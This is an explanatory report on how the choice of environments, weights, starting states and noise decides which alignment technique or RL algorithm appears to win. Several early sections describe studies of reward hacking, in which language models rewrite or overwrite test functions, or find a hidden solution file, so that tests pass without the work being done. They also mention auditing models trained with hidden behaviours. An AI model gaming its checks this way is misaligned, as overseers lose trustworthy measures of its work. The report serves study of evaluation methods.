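# How environments and starting conditions decide which alignment technique appears to win

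## What it means for one alignment technique to beat another

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system behave as its designers intend, or for checking whether it does. The term covers training methods, interventions during training (such as penalising a model when it cheats) and auditing tools, which help an investigator find out what a finished model has learned. Researchers choose between techniques by trying each one under several conditions, measuring the results and ranking them. The ranking can depend on the conditions, so a technique that comes first on easy tasks may come last on hard ones. When that happens, researchers have to decide which tasks matter before they can say which technique is better.

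### The quantity under comparison

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The system acts in an *environment*, a simulated task with its own rules and rewards. One full attempt at the task is an *episode*. At each step the system observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, formally a probability for each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, though many papers apply a discount factor so that later rewards count for less.

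A *level* is one instance of an environment, such as one maze layout. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, gives the example of a video game that randomly generates a new level for each episode, so the player faces a set of related problems. In Procgen, a suite of such games, a single number determines each level. According to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the standard Procgen protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full range of levels.

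Even within one level, episodes can begin in different places. The *initial-state distribution*, d₀, gives the probability of each starting state. Write V(π, s) for the average return of policy π in episodes that begin in state s. The expected return of the policy is then

J(π) = Σ d₀(s) × V(π, s), summed over all starting states s.

Expected return is a weighted average over starting states, and the experimenter sets the weights. Where an environment has many levels, the experimenter also weights the levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) averages over starting states within a level and then over a distribution of levels. Its running example is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze, where the cheese is in the top-left corner in most training levels. If the cheese is there in 99 levels out of 100 and finding it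 is worth 1, a policy of going to the corner has an expected return of 0.99 and a policy of going to the cheese has 1.00, a gap that most experiments would miss. If the cheese is outside the corner in every level, the same two policies score 0 and 1.

These terms also apply to language models. The prompt and any accompanying files are the initial state. The model's text and tool calls are its actions, and the reward might be 1 if its code passes the tests. So whoever picks the mix of prompts is picking an initial-state distribution.

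### What the score counts

Return alone is a poor measure of alignment because the reward may be misspecified. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment to study this problem. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test that checks its answer in another, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 when the test passes. The true reward, which the model never sees, is 1 when the arithmetic is right. An episode counts as *reward hacking* when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. For instance, the model might rewrite the test so that it always passes. A policy that did this in every episode would earn a perfect proxy return.

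Comparisons of training techniques therefore report the rate of the unwanted behaviour. But a technique that stopped a model from doing anything would bring that rate to zero, so comparisons must also measure how much task performance remains. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, measure both in a coding environment where a small open model, Qwen3-4B, can overwrite the function that runs the tests. They train with ten seeds per technique (a seed fixes the random choices of one run). A run counts as hacking if responses that use the loophole outnumber correct ones, or if the model's answers collapse. Afterwards they switch the loophole off and measure how many problems the model solves. They compare the results with the model before training, a model trained with the loophole and no intervention, and a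 model trained without the loophole. When a simple monitor penalised suspected hacks, most runs still hacked, and performance ended far below that of the model trained without the loophole. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also reports both hack rate and coding accuracy, for the same reason.

Auditing tools need another measure, the detection rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 *target models*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI investigator one extra tool at a time. The investigator ends each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them identifies the hidden behaviour. A tool's detection rate is the share of its runs that succeed, with 16 runs for every target model.

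### Five choices that come before the first run

Whatever the score, somebody has to settle five things first.

- The starting states: where in the task an episode begins, or which prompts a language model receives.
- The training levels. In the cheese maze, this means how often the cheese lies away from the corner.
- The difficulty of the tasks, meaning how rarely a model solves them. Wong and colleagues found that easier training problems led to less reward hacking, both with and without a monitor.
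- The model. For a training technique this is the starting model; of eight models that Khalifa and colleagues put straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to hack and six did not. For an auditing tool it is the target model. Sheshadri and colleagues found hidden behaviours easier to detect when the model had learned them from written descriptions than when it had learned them from demonstrations.
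- The variant of the environment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a word puzzle, Wordle, with the solution in a file that the model could find and read. The experimenters hid the file in six ways, from plain sight to encrypted in a dense directory tree. The puzzle stayed the same, and hacking fell as the file became harder to find.

A *setting* is one full combination of these choices. Results like the ones above show that the setting affects scores, which doesn't imply that it affects rankings. If a better hiding place cut hacking by 20 points under every technique, their ranking would not change.

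### Splitting a score into parts

Plant breeders have a standard way of keeping the two claims apart. Malosetti, Ribaut and van Eeuwijk (2013), in *The statistical analysis of multi-environment data*, write the yield of a variety in an environment as a sum. With alignment techniques in place of varieties, and settings in place of fields, the sum is

score = overall mean + technique effect + environment effect + interaction + noise.

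The technique effect is how far a technique's average over all settings lies from the overall mean. The environment effect is how much a setting raises or lowers every technique's result. The interaction is how much a particular technique's result in a particular setting differs from what the overall mean and these two effects predict. Noise is the variation between runs that differ only in their seed.

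Now subtract technique B's score from technique A's in the same setting. Both scores contain the same overall mean and the same environment effect, so those cancel:

A − B = (difference in technique effects) + (difference in interactions) + noise.

The difference in technique effects is the same in every setting. Without an interaction, the true gap between A and B would also be the same in every setting, and a graph of their scores across settings would show two parallel lines. The true ranking can reverse only if the interaction outweighs the difference in technique effects. A weaker interaction makes the lines diverge or converge without crossing, so the same technique stays ahead.

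Some evidence suggests that interactions are large for language models, though it comes from reasoning tests. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) splits the variance in reasoning scores into its sources. The largest were the difficulty of individual questions and the interactions of systems with benchmarks and with questions. Differences between repeated runs accounted for about 1% of the variance, and a quarter could not be explained by any factor the study observed.

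Malosetti and colleagues point out that the technique effect is only an average over the environments the experiment included, so dropping a few of them changes it. It is not a fixed property of the technique, though it looks like one.

### A worked example

Take two invented techniques against reward hacking. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the model still hacks, so lower is better.

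| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique A | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Technique B | 30 | 40 | 35 |

The overall mean is 35. Easy tasks average 15 points below it and hard tasks 15 above, and both technique effects are zero. A and B differ only in how they interact with task difficulty. A does 10 points better than the other terms predict on easy tasks and 10 points worse on hard ones, and B does the opposite.

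Let p be the share of easy tasks in the test. Technique A leaves 10p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 50p per cent of episodes hacked, and B leaves 30p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 10p per cent. A has the lower rate, and so wins, only when p is above one half. With 80% easy tasks, A leaves 20% of episodes hacked and B leaves 32%. With 20% easy tasks, A leaves 50% and B leaves 38%. Two laboratories could therefore test the same techniques on different mixes of tasks and publish opposite conclusions without either having made a mistake.

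Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that the overall score on a reinforcement learning benchmark is a weighted mean over environments, so an algorithm may rank first only because the weights favor it. Equal weights don't avoid this problem, because they are also a choice. The kind of average matters too. A and B tie on the ordinary average of an equal mix, but their geometric means are about 24 and 35, so A wins comfortably by that measure. Whichever average is used, A is better on easy tasks and B is better on hard ones.

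Whether a technique and an environment interact can also depend on the scale used. Suppose a technique halves hacking everywhere, from 80% to 40% in one setting and from 20% to 10% in another. Its benefit is 40 percentage points in the first and 10 in the second, which is an interaction. On a logarithmic scale the benefit is the same in both, so the interaction disappears. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains that factors that add up on one scale can interact on another, using the case of probabilities, which cannot go below zero or above one. But according to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, rescaling can remove only those interactions whose lines do not cross. Since most alignment scores are percentages, readers can learn rather little from a "significant interaction" between technique and environment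 until they check whether the lines cross.

### Three ways a ranking can change

A *rank reversal*, the case in the table, occurs when A beats B in one setting, B beats A in another, and both gaps are larger than noise explains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports one between DDPG and TRPO, two learning algorithms for simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, DDPG had a mean return of 5,037 (95% interval 3,664 to 6,574) and TRPO 1,255 (999 to 1,464). On the less stable Hopper, DDPG had 1,632 (607 to 2,370) and TRPO 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076). The winner changes, and the intervals don't overlap on either robot. A soybean study, *Comparing a Mixed Model Approach to Traditional Stability Estimators*, sorted such cases by the signs of the significant effects. The order changes if any of those signs differ; otherwise, only the distances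 between ranks change.

Sometimes the gap between techniques closes because they all succeed or all fail. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, two of the five models hacked in every episode when the solution file was in plain sight and never when it was any harder to find. A remedy for hacking tested on those two models in the harder variants would score perfectly even if it had no effect. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the interventions' coding accuracy also differs by no more than sampling variance once the loophole is removed. These ties are not evidence that the techniques prevent hacking equally well, because there was no hacking to prevent in these settings.

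The third possibility is that an apparent flip is just noise. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups differed so much that a standard test gave p = 0.0016, as though they came from two different algorithms. (Their comparison of DDPG with TRPO also rests on five runs each, so its intervals deserve some caution.) Language-model tests have the same weakness. AIME'24, a mathematics competition widely used as a benchmark, has 30 questions, so each is worth about 3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested several recent training methods on it and found that the improvements fell entirely within the base model's chance variation.

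Noise also depends on the scoring method. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) separated the effect of the training seed from chance variation in the test episodes for agents in a small grid world. When the score was a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, chance in the test episodes accounted for 76% of the variation between runs. The share of runs that hack is also based on yes-or-no verdicts, and with ten runs it can only change in steps of 10 percentage points. Adding runs reduces the noise but doesn't remove the interaction.

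A closing gap between two techniques can be mistaken for a reversal in their ranking. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods for training language models of several sizes on grade-school mathematics. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, came last of five offline methods with 38.7%, and plain imitation of good answers came first with 54.4%. At 7 billion, SimPO came first with 85.8% and imitation came last with 76.4%. Li calls this a complete inversion. It may be one, but a software bug had made runs with different seeds identical, and the repeat runs after the fix covered only smaller models, so the 7-billion figures amount to one run each. They also depend on a scorer that requires the right answer format. Based on Li's own figures for formatting, a more lenient scorer would put the two methods at about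 80.9% and 80.3%, which would mean that the gap had closed rather than reversed.

Li reports a second inversion at 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH, a harder test, SimPO rises from last place to second and the previous leader drops to fourth. But the gap between the best and worst techniques is 0.54 points on MATH, compared with 19.3 on the easier test. A score near 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the new ranking is not evidence of a reversal.

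## Deciding which environments the comparison should speak for

Anyone who says technique A beats technique B is making a claim about some population of environments, even if they never name it. Wong and colleagues tested their monitors in one coding environment with one loophole. Their ranking could be a claim about that environment, about coding tasks with any kind of loophole, or about reward hacking in general. Running more seeds in the same environment strengthens only the narrowest claim.

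Most of the evidence on how much the choice of environments matters comes from ordinary reinforcement learning and language-model benchmarks, where the methods are designed to raise scores rather than to make systems behave better. The same arithmetic applies to hack rates and detection rates, but rankings of alignment techniques may change more or less often than the rankings below.

### One junction or a whole city

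A traffic-signal controller must work at junctions with different lanes, speed limits and traffic, yet many researchers test on only one junction or a handful. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) asked whether the method that performs best at one junction also performs best across a city. They call a single junction a "point MDP" (Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an environment) and the full set a "family". A point MDP is what this report calls a level.

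For every level, the experiment trains a new model with each method and tests it on that same level. It therefore measures how reliably a learning method works across the family, not whether one trained policy transfers between levels. Like the expected return, a method's overall score is a weighted average. It averages the method's normalised scores on all levels, weighted by each level's importance.

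Testing on a single obstacle course can hide a difference between two learning algorithms. In a small experiment with a simulated quadcopter, PPO and TRPO did equally well on the easiest of five courses, but on another PPO led by about 0.75 on a scale where 1 means reaching the end of the course. Researchers often simplify a task to make it manageable, so the easiest course is a common choice.

For the traffic study, Jayawardana and colleagues took six controllers from the RESCO benchmark. Four of them learn. The other two are a tuned fixed-time controller, which repeats the same cycle of green lights, and "max pressure", a simple rule that gives green to the movements with the greatest queue pressure. They built the levels from road and traffic data for 164 intersections in Salt Lake City, and weighted each by how often its type occurs there. (The appendix counts 345 intersections, perhaps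 because many share the same features.) The score is the average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned fixed-time controller, so a score above 1 means longer delays than that controller produces.

The reported results came from a single junction in Ingolstadt, where the learned controller IPPO scored 0.84 and looked like a good choice. Across the Salt Lake City family it scored about 1.7, the worst of the six controllers. Both controllers that don't learn beat all four that do, even though the fixed-time controller had looked weak in the earlier results. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since adjusting a fixed-time controller for each junction takes much less effort than adjusting a learning algorithm. Jayawardana and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence against reinforcement learning for traffic signals.

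The comparison was repeated on three standard control tasks, with properties such as mass, length and gravity varied. The table compares the methods' rankings on the default version of each task with their rankings across all the variations.

| Task | Levels | Default level | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balance a pole on a cart) | 576 | Four methods tie at 1.0 | PPO, TRPO, DQN, ARS |
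| Pendulum (swing it upright) | 180 | TRPO first | SAC first |
| Half-cheetah (make a robot run) | 120 | SAC, TRPO, PPO, TD3 | SAC, TRPO, TD3, PPO |

The winner changes only on the pendulum when the methods are compared over the whole family of levels instead of the default level. On cartpole, the default level is too easy to separate the methods, but over the family, PPO solved 61% of levels optimally and TRPO 56%, and all four methods struggled on about 17%. On half-cheetah, the top two methods keep their places and the bottom two swap.

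Someone also had to choose these families. The cartpole levels are every combination of a few values for five properties, weighted equally, and a third of them set gravity to about a hundredth of Earth's, a condition few people need a controller for. The family ranking covers more conditions than the default level, but it is still a ranking for that grid. The traffic weights are better justified because they come from a real city.

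### What the weights decide

The weights can decide the winner only when technique A leads on some levels and technique B on others, as with the easy and hard tasks in the earlier example. The right weights then depend on what the comparison is for.

The supplement to *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares algorithms under five random sets of weights for the same 576 cartpole levels. PPO came first under one set and last under another. Random weights don't reflect anyone's priorities, but the supplement notes that traffic engineers in New York would choose different weights from engineers in Salt Lake City. The weights also don't have to match how often each environment occurs. A busy urban junction may deserve more weight than a more common type of suburban junction, and someone comparing remedies for reward hacking could reasonably give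 a rare loophole a large weight if exploiting it would do serious damage.

Most benchmark suites take one level from each of several tasks, which gives every other level a weight of zero. The supplement covers every such combination for pendulum, half-cheetah and a third task, mountain car. SAC came first in 43% of the combinations, TRPO in 26%, PPO in 19% and TD3 in 12%. SAC also came first on the default levels, but a different algorithm won in more than half of the combinations. The count treats any difference in score as a difference in rank, so some of these changes may be noise.

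Reweighting doesn't always change a ranking much. *BankerToolBench* (2026) scores AI agents on investment-banking tasks with a rubric whose criteria carry weights of 1, 3, 5 or 10. Its developers recomputed the ranking with flatter and steeper scales, the steepest being 1, 9, 25 and 100, and with the weight of each category of criteria tripled in turn. No model moved by more than one place. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, never fell below 0.944. Ignoring ties, this means at least 97% of model pairs kept their order, since that share equals (τ + 1)/2. The better models were probably better on most criteria, so changing the weights had little effect on the ranking.

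A vote, in which one model ranks above another if it wins on more criteria, avoids the need for weights but doesn't always produce a consistent order. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) tries this with accuracy, running time and answer length, over 4,731 combinations of model sets and exam subjects. In 906 of them, nearly one in five, the votes gave no consistent order, which can happen when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

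### The benchmark lottery

Leaving out some tasks, which gives them a weight of zero and the rest a weight of one, is enough to change many published rankings. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) recomputed scores on subsets of the tasks in four benchmarks and re-ranked the models for each subset.

The first comparison covered about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different orderings of the top three. Another comparison covered 32 models on a suite of 19 image tasks, and 12 different models won at least one task. The ranking on a single image task had an average rank correlation (τ) of about 0.60 with the ranking on the full suite, and for some tasks the correlation was negative.

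In their re-analysis of Long Range Arena, which tests language-model architectures on long inputs, BigBird has the best average score but comes first on none of the five tasks in the analysis. Four other architectures share those wins. A user who needs only one kind of task would do better with the architecture that wins it, while a user who expects all five kinds might well prefer BigBird.

Dehghani and colleagues compared seven reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from logged data. The average τ between the ranking on one task and the overall ranking was about 0.49 for 46 Atari games and 0.54 for nine control tasks. This means that, on average, the two rankings agreed on the order of about three-quarters of the pairs of algorithms.

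They call this a lottery because a method can succeed by suiting the tasks that its field happens to have adopted. The counts take each score at face value, though, so a new winner may lead by less than chance variation. The choice of tasks also doesn't decide everything. In a closer look at a smaller group of models, three architectures never reached the top five in any of the SuperGLUE selections shown. A benchmark can be good at weeding out poor methods and still be a bad guide to which of two good ones is better, which is usually what people want to know.

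Algorithms can rank differently on two versions of the same task. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared algorithms on two popular versions of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In the version from OpenAI's Gym, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment matched or beat SAC, which doesn't learn one. In DeepMind's version, SAC struggled, but the other two earned no reward. The comparison used 30 seeds, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepMind's version gives the robot an extra joint, uses a different reward, and continues the episode after the robot falls over. Letting Gym episodes continue after a fall hurt one of the model-learning algorithms but had little effect on the other, so that feature alone doesn't explain the gap. Voelcker and colleagues argue that researchers have never established what either Hopper is supposed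 to represent, and so have no basis for preferring one result to the other.

Scoring rules also cause some of the disagreement between benchmarks. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two benchmarks on which agents try to make software run faster. The same public submissions appear on both, but the Spearman correlation between their ranks is 0.452 (1 would mean identical orders). Rescoring one benchmark's outputs with a rule similar to the other's raised the correlation to 0.762 and reduced the number of submission pairs ranked in opposite orders from nine to six. The rest of the disagreement presumably comes from the tasks and how the agents performed on them.

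### Learning methods that help in one environment and hurt in another

In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a set of environments for this kind of question. They used coding agents to generate text-based environments from 100 themes, and 65 passed the automatic checks. From those, they chose 36 that had varied rules and were neither trivial nor too hard to be informative. The final set has 358 levels.

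The study compared eight methods for improving a language-model agent without retraining it. In each, a second model reads records of the agent's attempts, either to work out the environment's rules or to look for the agent's mistakes, and then rewrites the agent's prompt or code. Some methods keep only the version with the highest reward, while others keep every version that no other beats on both reward and cost.

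The table gives normalised rewards for two of these methods, both of which rewrite the prompt, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the agent. The codes 26-TA and 33-AD stand for two of the six environments in this experiment.

| | 26-TA | 33-AD | Average over six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 62.7 | 66.5 | 35.0 |
| Work out the rules, keep the best version | 62.7 | 81.6 | 38.7 |
| Correct mistakes, keep all unbeaten versions | 88.5 | 68.9 | 43.0 |

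Correcting mistakes beats working out the rules by 25.8 points on 26-TA but trails it by 12.7 on 33-AD. In a weighted average of these two environments, working out the rules wins only if 33-AD has more than about two-thirds of the weight. The average over all six environments favours correcting mistakes, which would be poor advice for someone whose problem resembles 33-AD. A method can also do harm, as when correcting mistakes while keeping only the best version lowered the score on 26-TA to 52.3, ten points below no learning. These figures are averages over three runs without error bars, so the smaller differences may not be real.

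Across all 36 environments, the best single method gained only 3 points, compared with 8 in the experiment above. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of any fixed method shrinks as environments become more diverse. That may be right, but they also switched to another agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tested only four methods, which could also explain the smaller gain. Choosing the best of the four separately for each environment would have added another 5.4 points. Some of that is almost certainly luck, because the same scores are used to choose the methods and to measure the gain.

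### Smaller sets that keep the ranking

Testing in many environments is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that one leaderboard spent roughly $40,000 to test agents on nine benchmarks, running each configuration once. Researchers have therefore looked for small sets of tasks that rank systems in the same order as the full set.

Ndzomga's rule keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. In a standard model of test questions, the information in a task with pass rate p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at one half and zero when every agent passes or every agent fails. Across seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and rankings on the remaining tasks had an average Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the full rankings. Random subsets of the same size sometimes did as well, but on one web-browsing benchmark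 their correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 depending on the draw. The rule works poorly when few tasks fall in the middle range, as on a scientific coding benchmark where only four of 65 did.

Other work suggests that careful sampling matters more in some fields than in others. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, describe each dataset by its features and pick datasets that are far apart in those features. For time series, five well-chosen datasets out of 112 produced a ranking of 35 methods that had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. For recommender systems, no strategy preserved the order better than random choice. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) finds that a well-chosen random subset is competitive with more elaborate methods, and has its clearest advantage when only a few models have complete results. The subset should also work for systems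 whose results weren't used to choose it. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate computers, checks this by leaving out one agent at a time, selecting tasks using the other agents' results, and comparing the omitted agent's score on the subset with its full score.

All these studies of selection treat the full benchmark's results as correct. Ndzomga acknowledges that benchmark tasks are a convenience sample, but argues that rankings are distorted less than scores, because shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change the order. This holds when a distortion affects every system alike, but not when different tasks favour different systems. If the full set over-represents tasks that suit technique A, a subset that perfectly reproduces the full set's ranking will also favour A.

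Borrowing the middle-range rule for alignment also risks discarding rare but serious failures. Researchers would keep only the loopholes that a moderate share of models exploit and drop those that almost no model exploits.

A user may not need a full ranking. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) deals with a buyer who wants the most accurate coding agent under a cost limit. It judges its selection method by whether the chosen agent actually stays within the limit and is close to the best agent that does, regardless of how the other agents rank.

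### The case for a fixed benchmark

When researchers each choose their own environments, they can end up with a set-up that suits their method without meaning to cheat. Dehghani and colleagues describe how much set-ups have varied in fields without an agreed benchmark. Papers on recommender systems split the same data in different ways and report different measures, and in one case the ranking of the same methods changes with the measure. Papers on Atari games have used either 49 or 57 games, and have differed on whether a training episode ends when the player loses a life or when the game is over.

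A fixed set of environments takes away most of that freedom, because its weights, though they may be arbitrary, were set before the new technique existed. It also makes results from different laboratories comparable, and nobody has to rerun every older method. Estimating performance across a whole family of environments can require a lot of training. When Jayawardana and colleagues tried to estimate scores for the traffic family from a sample of junctions, their best method grouped similar junctions and tested one from each group. It became reasonably accurate once the sample reached half the family, which still means training about 80 models for each learning method.

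These are good reasons to keep a fixed set, but they don't make it representative. Researchers can keep the set if they narrow their claim. The benchmark can support the claim that A scores higher than B on these nine control tasks, weighted equally, but the claim that A is the better way to control robots needs a separate argument that the nine tasks represent the work of the robots in question. Voelcker and colleagues find that this argument is missing.

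Publishing the result for every environment makes the narrow claim more useful. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators for a single file with one row for each pair of agent and task. Readers with different priorities can then reweight the results without rerunning anything, but only across the environments already in the set. If every environment used to test a remedy for reward hacking has a test function that the model can overwrite, readers have no scores for any other kind of loophole.

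## Choosing the states in which episodes start

After choosing an environment and its levels, researchers still have to decide where in a level each episode begins. This matters because a test covers only the states that the agent reaches, and those depend on the starting state as well as the agent's actions. If every episode begins in the same state, nothing in the environment is random, and the agent always picks the same action in the same state, then every episode is identical and a thousand episodes provide no more information than one. An agent that has memorised one good sequence of actions can then score as well as an agent that copes with whatever happens.

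### Memorised Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test for reinforcement learning, contains dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. The console had no source of randomness, so in the original version of the test, each game began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same outcome.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) measured how far an algorithm could get by exploiting the determinism of Atari games. The algorithm, called the Brute, stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried in a tree. It replays the best sequence found so far and occasionally inserts a random action in search of a better one. The Brute can't apply what it learns in one situation to a similar one. The paper compared it with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the pixels on the screen.

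Researchers have used several methods to make memorisation harder:

- Random "no-ops". The episode begins with a random number of do-nothing actions, so the game has moved on a little before the agent takes control.
- Human starts. The episode begins in a state sampled from a recording of human play.
- Sticky actions. At every step there is a fixed probability, usually 0.25, that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This changes the dynamics of the whole episode and leaves the starting state alone.

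The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training, with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

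The winner changes on Asterix and Space Invaders, and these are true rank reversals because the gaps in both directions are more than three times the largest standard deviation between runs. DQN was ahead either way on the other three games, so a researcher who tested only on those would have seen nothing wrong with the deterministic version.

Random starts alone would probably not have exposed the Brute. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like it still perform well with no-ops or human starts, because the game is still deterministic once it starts. If the number of no-ops ranges from 0 to 30, there are only 31 possible starts, and an algorithm could memorise a sequence of actions for each. In Freeway, the no-ops have no effect.

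Random starts do catch cruder memorisation. Machado and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison of two agents produced by HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks. One agent had trained in the deterministic games and the other with some randomness. The first did better in the deterministic games, but its performance fell much more when the experimenters added different kinds of randomness, including random no-ops.

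A different problem with human starts is that somebody has to pick them. They also change what a score means. A player can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not in an episode that begins when much of the game is already over.

### Where Rainbow's rivals change places

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combines six improvements to DQN in one agent, also called Rainbow, and tests it from two sets of starting states. In the first, each episode starts after a random number of no-ops, up to 30, as in training. In the second, each episode starts from a state in the early part of a human expert's game. The table gives each agent's median score over 57 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is an average human expert. Distributional DQN, Noisy DQN and Double DQN (DDQN) each add one of the six improvements to DQN, while Prioritized DDQN and Dueling DDQN build on DDQN.

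| Agent | No-op starts | Rank | Human starts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 223% | 1 | 153% | 1 |
| Distributional DQN | 164% | 2 | 125% | 3 |
| Dueling DDQN | 151% | 3 | 117% | 4 |
| Prioritized DDQN | 140% | 4 | 128% | 2 |
| Noisy DQN | 118% | 5 | 102% | 6 |
| DDQN | 117% | 6 | 110% | 5 |
| DQN | 79% | 7 | 68% | 7 |

Rainbow stays first and DQN last under both no-op and human starts, but three of the 21 pairs of agents change order. Under human starts, Prioritized DDQN overtakes two rivals, and DDQN overtakes Noisy DQN. The most likely true reversal is between Dueling DDQN and Prioritized DDQN, because Dueling DDQN leads by 11 points under no-ops and trails by 11 under human starts. In each of the other two pairs, one of the gaps is only 1 or 3 points. Even the 11-point gaps are somewhat uncertain, because the medians have no error bars and several come from earlier papers rather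 than new runs.

Every agent scored lower from human starts than from no-op starts. Hessel and colleagues treat the drop as a measure of how far an agent has over-fitted to its own way of playing. Rainbow's drop was the largest in absolute terms. It still ranked first, but its lead over the runner-up fell from 59 points to 25, and the runner-up changed from Distributional DQN to Prioritized DDQN.

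Comparing scores across papers is riskier, because papers often differ in several rules at once. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, re-tested Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 possible joystick actions and no signal when the player loses a life. On a scale where 100% is the human world record, its median fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. That drop of 1.59 points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under equal rules. A new algorithm tested under the stricter rules could improve on Rainbow by almost as much as Rainbow improved on DQN and still look no better than Rainbow's published score. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each rule. None of the changes the paper recommends involves the starting state, since its protocol starts each game in the same state and relies on sticky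 actions for variety.

### Taking over from another agent

A wider range of starting states is only useful if success is possible from them. A robot that begins an episode in mid-fall will hit the ground whatever its policy, so its failure doesn't help evaluate the policy. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) solves this by using states from which other agents had gone on to succeed.

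The experimenters trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four simulated robots. From each agent's 200 runs, they kept the 100 with the highest return and sampled five states from each run. Another agent then took over in one of those states, and it failed if the robot fell within a set number of steps.

On Humanoid, a two-legged robot with a complicated body, agents trained with PPO failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests. They failed 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents that differed only in their random seed. For agents trained with SAC, the failure rate rose from under 1% to 38.0%. Lan and colleagues watched the robots and found that each agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture. An agent that takes over has to move the robot from the other agent's posture to its own without letting it fall, which it never had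 to learn in training.

Ordinary tests can hide a large difference between algorithms. On Walker2d, a simpler two-legged robot, PPO agents never failed in states from their own runs, and SAC agents failed in 0.78% of theirs. But in states taken from SAC agents, other SAC agents failed 26.9% of the time and PPO agents failed 87.0% of the time. On the four-legged Ant, which is hard to tip over, the corresponding figures were 2.7% and 4.0%. How much the starting states matter therefore depends on the robot, and someone who ran the relay test only on Ant might conclude that ordinary tests are good enough.

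Lan and colleagues also trained SAC agents that began about 90% of their training episodes in states from 16 other agents. On Humanoid, these agents failed more often than plain SAC in the ordinary test (2.65% against 0.62%), but less often when they took over from SAC agents (13.2% against 38.0%). A researcher who ran only the ordinary test would have rejected the agents that did better overall. But the failure rates vary a great deal, with a standard deviation of 34 points around the 38.0%, and the apparent reversal doesn't occur on the other two robots in this experiment, where the extra starts lowered the failure rate in both tests.

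Adding starts can also increase failures. When the extra states came from only one other agent, the Humanoid failure rate in the relay test was 55.7%, higher than with no extra starts, perhaps because the new agents over-fitted to that agent's style. A third method restarts an agent in states from its own earlier runs, favouring those from which it predicts it will do badly. This method beat plain SAC in both tests on all three robots, so training an agent on unusual starts doesn't have to worsen its performance from the usual ones.

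### Penalties for side effects

In work on side effects, the starting state can be part of the alignment technique itself. A side effect is a disruption that the task didn't require, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

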